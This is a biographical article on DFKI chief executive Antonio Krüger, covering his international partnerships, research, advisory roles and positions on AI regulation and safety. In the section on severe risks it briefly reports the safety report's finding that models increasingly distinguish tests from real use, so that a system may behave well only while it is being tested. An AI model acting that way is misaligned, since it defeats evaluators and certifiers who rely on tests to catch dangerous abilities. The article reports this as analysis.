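Krüger's longest-running foreign partnership is with Inria, the French national institute for digital science and technology. DFKI and Inria signed a memorandum of understanding in Saarbrücken on 22 January 2020, the first anniversary of the Aachen Treaty on Franco-German cooperation. According to Kooperation international's *INRIA and DFKI sign Memorandum of Understanding for Cooperation in Artificial Intelligence*, the memorandum was meant to formalise their cooperation in AI.

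Joint projects followed, including RoGSiLT, in which researchers from both institutes are working on translation between spoken languages and German and French sign language. According to DFKI, they are building new collections of sign language videos with matching text because too little such material exists to train good systems. CLIMACTIC covers production planning for manufacturers that make goods to order. The NEARBY team wanted to make brain-computer interfaces reliable outside the laboratory, where electrical noise and differences between people and sessions make brain signals hard to read. The team was due to present its final results at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, in June 2026, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Working Together for Applied AI* (2026).

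At the same fair, on 18 June, DFKI and Inria agreed to set up a French-German Center on Artificial Intelligence. Its core is to be a "Project Factory" that turns joint research into prototypes and software, with companies from both countries taking part. The plans also include researcher exchanges, summer schools, and a think tank to advise on regulation, ethics and standards. Other universities and research groups can join.

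Krüger said the center moved "beyond mere declarations of intent", which fairly describes the plan but not yet the center. DFKI's *Milestone for Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026) gives a timetable, with offices at existing DFKI and Inria locations from July 2026 and the first programs late in the year, but no budget or staff numbers. The budget and staffing will determine whether the center does more than the joint projects already did.

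DFKI also announced a partnership with Mila, a Canadian non-profit AI institute, at the All In conference in Montréal, presumably in September 2026, when Germany was the conference's guest country. Mila grew out of a partnership between the Université de Montréal and McGill University, and the Canadian and Quebec governments support it. Canada and Germany had prepared for such cooperation in February with a joint declaration on AI and a new alliance to reduce their dependence on foreign technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

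DFKI has agreed to exchange research results with the Luxembourg AI Factory, which gives companies and researchers access to supercomputers suited to AI. Luxembourg Trade & Invest's *Luxembourg AI Factory and DFKI boost EU AI ambitions* presents the agreement as part of building up European AI capacity.

### The Cognitive Assistants department

DFKI named three strategic fields in *AI as a Transformer* (April 2026), a press release for the Hannover Messe industrial fair. "Trusted AI" covers systems that can be checked and certified, for example in factories and critical infrastructure. "Health AI" includes diagnosis and rehabilitation, and "Space AI" includes satellite data and robots for the Moon. Krüger's own subject, how people and computers work together, can contribute to all three but is not one of them.

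He pursues it as head of the Cognitive Assistants department. Karger's announcement of Krüger's appointment as CEO mentions his retail laboratory but not this department, so he may have taken it over later.

His recent papers suggest what the department works on, though some may belong more to his university laboratory. Many are about touch in virtual reality. One recurring topic is hand redirection, in which the headset shows the user's hand slightly away from its real position so that one physical object can stand in for several virtual ones. This works only if the user does not notice the shift, and Krüger and his colleagues have studied how large it can be and whether to make it while the user blinks.

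Other papers deal with systems that predict what a person is about to do. In 2025 Krüger co-wrote one on predicting grasps from finger movements and another on how mental workload affects the recognition of a surgeon's intentions during robot-assisted surgery. The Saarbrücken navigation group had already planned a system that would infer intentions. Krüger has also worked repeatedly on cars that drive themselves part of the time and must hand control back to the driver. Another 2025 paper, on tour guides' views of virtual and augmented reality, returns to the topic of guiding people through a city.

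Krüger has kept publishing as CEO, but less often. The bibliography site CSAuthors lists 28 of his papers for 2019, 25 for 2020, 23 for 2021, and between 15 and 18 a year from 2022 to 2024. It lists only eight for 2025, though that list may be incomplete. Nearly all of these papers have several authors, so they are better evidence that his research groups remained active than of how much time he still had for research himself.

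## Advisory posts, memberships and public positions on AI

DFKI's web page on Krüger lists 15 outside posts and memberships, past and present, without starting dates. Three of them are missing from the CV that DFKI published in 2024: the Italian academy of engineering and technology (ITATEC), Saarland's advisory board on climate protection, and the advisory board of #SheTransformsIT, an initiative for women in computing. Krüger therefore probably took them up later.

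ITATEC is the only learned academy that lists him as a member. He also sits in the Senate of acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, which is separate from its membership. Acatech elects members for their scientific work, while its Senate consists largely of people who run companies and research organizations and advise the academy on strategy. Krüger probably owes his seat to his post at DFKI. Neither the web page nor DFKI's CV mentions a prize for his research. He served on the jury for the science prize of the EHI Foundation, which supports retail research.

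Krüger chairs the scientific advisory board of OFFIS, a computer science institute in Oldenburg, and the international advisory committee of NICT, Japan's national institute for information and communications technology. Such boards assess an institute's research and advise its managers, but they do not run it. DFKI also has a site in Oldenburg, so it may compete with OFFIS for state money. Krüger is an ordinary member of similar boards at RWTH Aachen University's AI center and at Pro2Future, an Austrian center for industrial research.

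He also advises two regional governments, through the research and science council of Carinthia in southern Austria and the Saarland climate board. There is no public record of what he has contributed to either. Most of his other posts are with smaller bodies, such as a start-up incubator and a foundation's innovation cluster in the Saarland town of Dillingen.

### The Enquete Commission on AI

In June 2018, the Bundestag, Germany's federal parliament, set up an Enquete Commission on AI. Such commissions are temporary bodies in which members of parliament and outside experts study a subject and report on it. Krüger, who would become CEO of DFKI in November 2019, was one of the commission's experts from its start on 27 September 2018, according to Saarland Informatics Campus' *Professor Antonio Krüger is appointed to the "Artificial Intelligence" Inquiry Commission* (2018). The commission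 had 19 members of parliament and 19 experts, who held 94 meetings in full session and in project groups (INPUT Consulting, 2020).

The parliamentary groups chose the experts for the Bundestag's study commission on artificial intelligence. *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (Bartol and Röspel, 2018) presents the Social Democrats' experts. The Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020) lists Krüger under the conservative CDU/CSU, though experts do not have to belong to the party that nominates them. Krüger worked in two of the six project groups, one on health and the other on work, education and research.

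The commission's task was to examine how AI affects society, the economy and the environment, and to recommend what lawmakers should do. According to the English summary from the Bundestag (2020), it wanted AI to serve human well-being and leave people in control of their decisions. It called for far more research money, a common European strategy, and trusted intermediaries through which organizations could share data. It preferred to extend each sector's existing rules, enforced by authorities that knew the sector, and saw no urgent need for new liability law. Members disagreed about whether to sort AI systems into general risk classes in advance. The commission also wanted Germany to work towards a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

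Krüger's group on work, education and research had little evidence to go on. Only 6% of German companies used AI in 2020, and another 22% were testing it or planning to. According to the Bundestag's summary of the group's provisional findings, AI that helps people at work can easily end up restricting their freedom to decide. The group recommended that humans keep making personnel decisions and that employees have a say from the moment a company defines what an AI system is for. The summary gives the majority view and does not record how Krüger voted.

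Krüger did sign two dissents by the CDU/CSU members. The first concerned the chapter on data and the recommendations on AI and law, and the second concerned the chapter on people and society and the recommendations on media markets. The second dissent was most likely directed at a proposed digital tax on online platforms' AI-based services, since this was the chapter's main proposal for media markets. The tax was meant to protect media diversity. Two of the CDU/CSU's own experts, Alexander Filipović and Jörg Müller-Lietzkow, had worked on the media group's report and signed only the first dissent. Krüger had not been in that group.

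### The AI competence centers

The German government funds a network of six AI competence centers. DFKI is one, and the other five are at universities: BIFOLD in Berlin, MCML in Munich, Lamarr in Dortmund and Bonn, ScaDS.AI in Dresden and Leipzig, and TUE.AI in Tübingen. The network is meant to make German AI research more visible abroad and to support AI that serves the public.

Krüger became head of its scientific committee for one year on 1 January 2025, according to DFKI. The announcement describes only one duty, organizing the annual All Hands Meeting, where up to 300 scientists from the centers present their work. The post therefore seems to have mainly involved coordination, and nothing in the announcement suggests that he could direct the other centers' research or budgets.

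The six centers are also funded differently. The university centers have shared up to €50 million a year in permanent institutional funding since July 2022. DFKI, which has no fixed public budget, can get up to €11 million a year from the research ministry, but only as project funding.

### The International AI Safety Report

DFKI's *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit* introduced Krüger as the German government's representative among the 96 experts involved in the first full edition of the *International AI Safety Report*, which came out in January 2025. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the international report, which reviews research on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it poses and how people can manage them. It grew out of the AI summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023.

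Krüger sits on the Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organizations nominate its members, who advise Bengio on the report's content. Many countries chose officials, such as France's national coordinator for AI, but Germany chose Krüger, the head of a research company. Members also promote the findings at home, under terms set out in the British government's *International AI Safety Report: expert advisory panel members*.

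Krüger therefore advised on the second edition, of February 2026, but a separate team of more than 30 people wrote it and had full discretion over the text. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) state that the panel "provided technical feedback only" and that neither the report nor the panel endorses any particular policy. They add that the text does not necessarily represent the views of anyone in the writing or advisory groups, or of the governments that supported it. Krüger's place on the panel does not show which passages he agreed with, whether he objected to any, or whether the writers accepted his comments.

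Krüger called the 2025 edition of the report "a good, comprehensive assessment of the risks of AI", according to DFKI. He gave this endorsement in a press release, separately from his work on the panel. On its web page about him, DFKI counts him among "96 AI experts" under the heading of the 2026 edition. That number is for the 2025 edition; Bengio and colleagues put the 2026 figure at over 100.

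### Positions on AI policy

Krüger speaks about AI policy as the head of DFKI, a company that depends on public grants and industrial contracts. Much of what he recommends, including more research money, closer work with industry and better tests of AI systems, would support work that DFKI does. He knows the subject and may well be right, but he has an interest in the outcome.

His motto on the DFKI page is that "exceptional AI is always designed with humans in mind", which fits a career spent on how people use computers. His argument for it is mostly practical. In January 2025 he warned that systems which do not work in people's interests could have a creeping influence on society once they are part of everyday life. The motto leaves open what designing for people requires, since a system can be easy and pleasant to use and still weaken its users' own abilities. In the zoo experiment in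 Münster, a guide that spared walkers almost all effort left them with a poor idea of where things were. DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026) describes a more serious case, in which doctors who had used AI assistance became less attentive and less able to detect tumors.

Krüger is more specific about European sovereignty, by which he means the ability to build and run AI without depending on foreign suppliers. In a keynote at the Rise of AI conference in Berlin in spring 2026, he argued that Europe had an unusual opportunity because it was becoming more attractive to international researchers, new computing infrastructure was being built, and European industry had more than 15 years of data from digitizing its business. He expects that data to matter for "physical AI", models that deal with machines and the material world. DFKI's *Europe's best chance for AI leadership*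 also reports his view that Germany and France should lead, and that Europe should work more closely with Canada on reliable AI. DFKI's agreements with Inria in France and Mila in Canada are consistent with this view.

Krüger has also complained that Europe talks about sovereignty more than it pays for it. In February 2026 he said that safe AI would come only if the EU backed its talk with investment in infrastructure and research.

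Some of these positions rest on a technical argument. In DFKI's *AI Action Summit*, from February 2025, Krüger and three DFKI colleagues, Andreas Dengel, Kristian Kersting and Philipp Slusallek, wrote that the American strategy of making generative models ever larger had fundamental limits. They argued that such models work with probabilities and do not master deep symbolic generalization, roughly the ability to apply abstract rules to new cases. They proposed "neuro-explicit" AI, which combines a model that learns from data with a component containing explicit knowledge and rules of logic, so that people can check how the system reached a decision. Europe could then compete on reliability, and its systems could more easily meet the transparency requirements of European law.

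Later results have weakened the claim about limits. Bengio and colleagues found that leading systems had since reached gold-medal standard on questions from the International Mathematical Olympiad, which demand long chains of abstract reasoning. Much of the progress came from letting models do more computing before they answer, though larger initial training runs were also still helping. The argument about checking remains stronger, because the same systems still failed at some simple tasks, such as counting the objects in a picture. A hospital or a carmaker may reasonably want a system whose decisions it can verify, even if another scores higher on average. But Krüger and his colleagues offered no test results showing that neuro-explicit systems can match large models on general tasks, and European sovereignty would be worth less if such systems cannot.

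Krüger's longest-standing theme is moving research into industry. The Bundestag's profile of him as a commission expert already listed the transfer of computer science into retail among his main concerns. At the Hannover Messe in April 2026, he addressed industry as a whole, telling companies that did not yet use AI in their products and processes to start now or risk losing their competitive edge, according to the German science news service idw. He argues that Europe now has both the ideas and the beginnings of the infrastructure, and that the economic value will go to those who apply them. In the Berlin keynote, he named trusted AI and small language models among the areas where Europe should do much more to turn research into products.

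German manufacturers may need less persuading than the warning implies. In a survey reported by junge Welt, a left-wing daily, 65% of industrial companies in Germany said they already used AI in production, compared with 61% in the EU and 56% worldwide. But a factory with one bought-in inspection system would count as using AI, and Krüger wants companies to build on European research.

### Regulation

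Krüger supports regulating AI but does not want regulation to be Europe's whole strategy. In August 2022, while the EU was still negotiating its AI Act, he told Table.Media that the law could make Europe a pioneer, but that "regulation must not stifle innovation". In January 2025 he asked Germany and the EU to invest more in safety technology rather than only contain risks with rules. He and three co-authors took a more favorable view of the Act in a text they wrote the following month. They regarded clear rules as a condition of public acceptance and wanted standard tests and certificates for uses such as medical diagnosis and autonomous systems.

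Krüger argues that strict rules can help the companies that follow them. According to DFKI's *Prof Antonio Krüger at GITEX EUROPE*, he said at the Berlin trade fair that makers of trustworthy AI would benefit from regulatory certainty and growing international demand.

The strongest objection is that European rules have not yet created much certainty. The white paper *Simplifying European AI Regulation* (2025), based on interviews, found that the AI Act overlaps with EU rules on medical devices, machinery and financial services. Smaller companies often struggle to work out which rules apply to a product and how to prove they comply with all of them. Some large companies are hostile too. Siemens chief Roland Busch threatened to move planned AI investment elsewhere unless the Act changed, and Gunther Kegel, head of the electrical industry association ZVEI, said further laws for industrial AI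 were unnecessary for now, junge Welt reported.

Busch and Kegel have an obvious interest in lighter rules, so the finding about smaller companies is more troubling for Krüger. These are the firms he most wants to adopt AI, and they can least afford lawyers. His argument could still work if Europe made the rules simpler and the tests cheaper. He has a stake in that solution too, because DFKI works on certification for small and medium-sized companies in a project called MISSION KI.

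### Severe risks and a German safety institute

In January 2025 Krüger said he saw the greatest danger in faulty AI systems. When the Bavarian broadcaster BR24 asked him that year whether AI was killing our future, he said no and pointed to its economic potential for Europe (Saarland University, 2025). He is not known to have said how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or whether developers should pause. He has called the advance of AI "unstoppable", which suggests he would not expect a pause to work.

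Bengio and colleagues treat loss of human control as a risk in its own right, separate from ordinary faults. They also report that models increasingly distinguish between a test and real use. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed before a model's release. This is a problem for Krüger's position, which relies heavily on testing and certification. Repeated testing can find ordinary faults, but a system that behaves well only during tests would still pass.

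By February 2026 he was putting more weight on safety. He said there was still no "airbag for AI", a reliable mechanism to protect people before major damage occurs, and that other leading AI nations were a step ahead of Germany. He called for a German AI safety institute that would monitor the technology and its risks and continuously advise the federal government. This was his own proposal rather than the panel's, since the *International AI Safety Report* makes no specific policy recommendations.

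Four months later, on 8 June, Germany's National Security Council decided to set up the institute, according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026). Krüger's appeal may have helped, but Germany had already committed at the 2024 Seoul summit to supporting such institutes.

DFKI also stood to gain from a German AI safety institute. Its researchers Kristian Kersting, Kevin Baum and Patrick Schramowski had worked with colleagues from Oxford, Freiburg and the CISPA research center to develop a detailed concept for one, according to CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?*. Saarbrücken, where DFKI has one of its oldest sites, was one of the cities that wanted to host it. The government chose Berlin, where the institute had opened by 1 September under the digital and interior ministries (why.berlin's *Berlin Gets Germany's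 New AI Safety Institute*, 2026).

Bitkom and DFKI researchers also disagreed about what the institute should do. Bitkom, the digital industry association, wanted it to study only the threats that the most advanced models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. DFKI researchers wanted it to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight and the use of AI in areas such as employment and health care, Tech Policy Press reported. Krüger's description of the institute in February fits either version, and he has not publicly said which he prefers.
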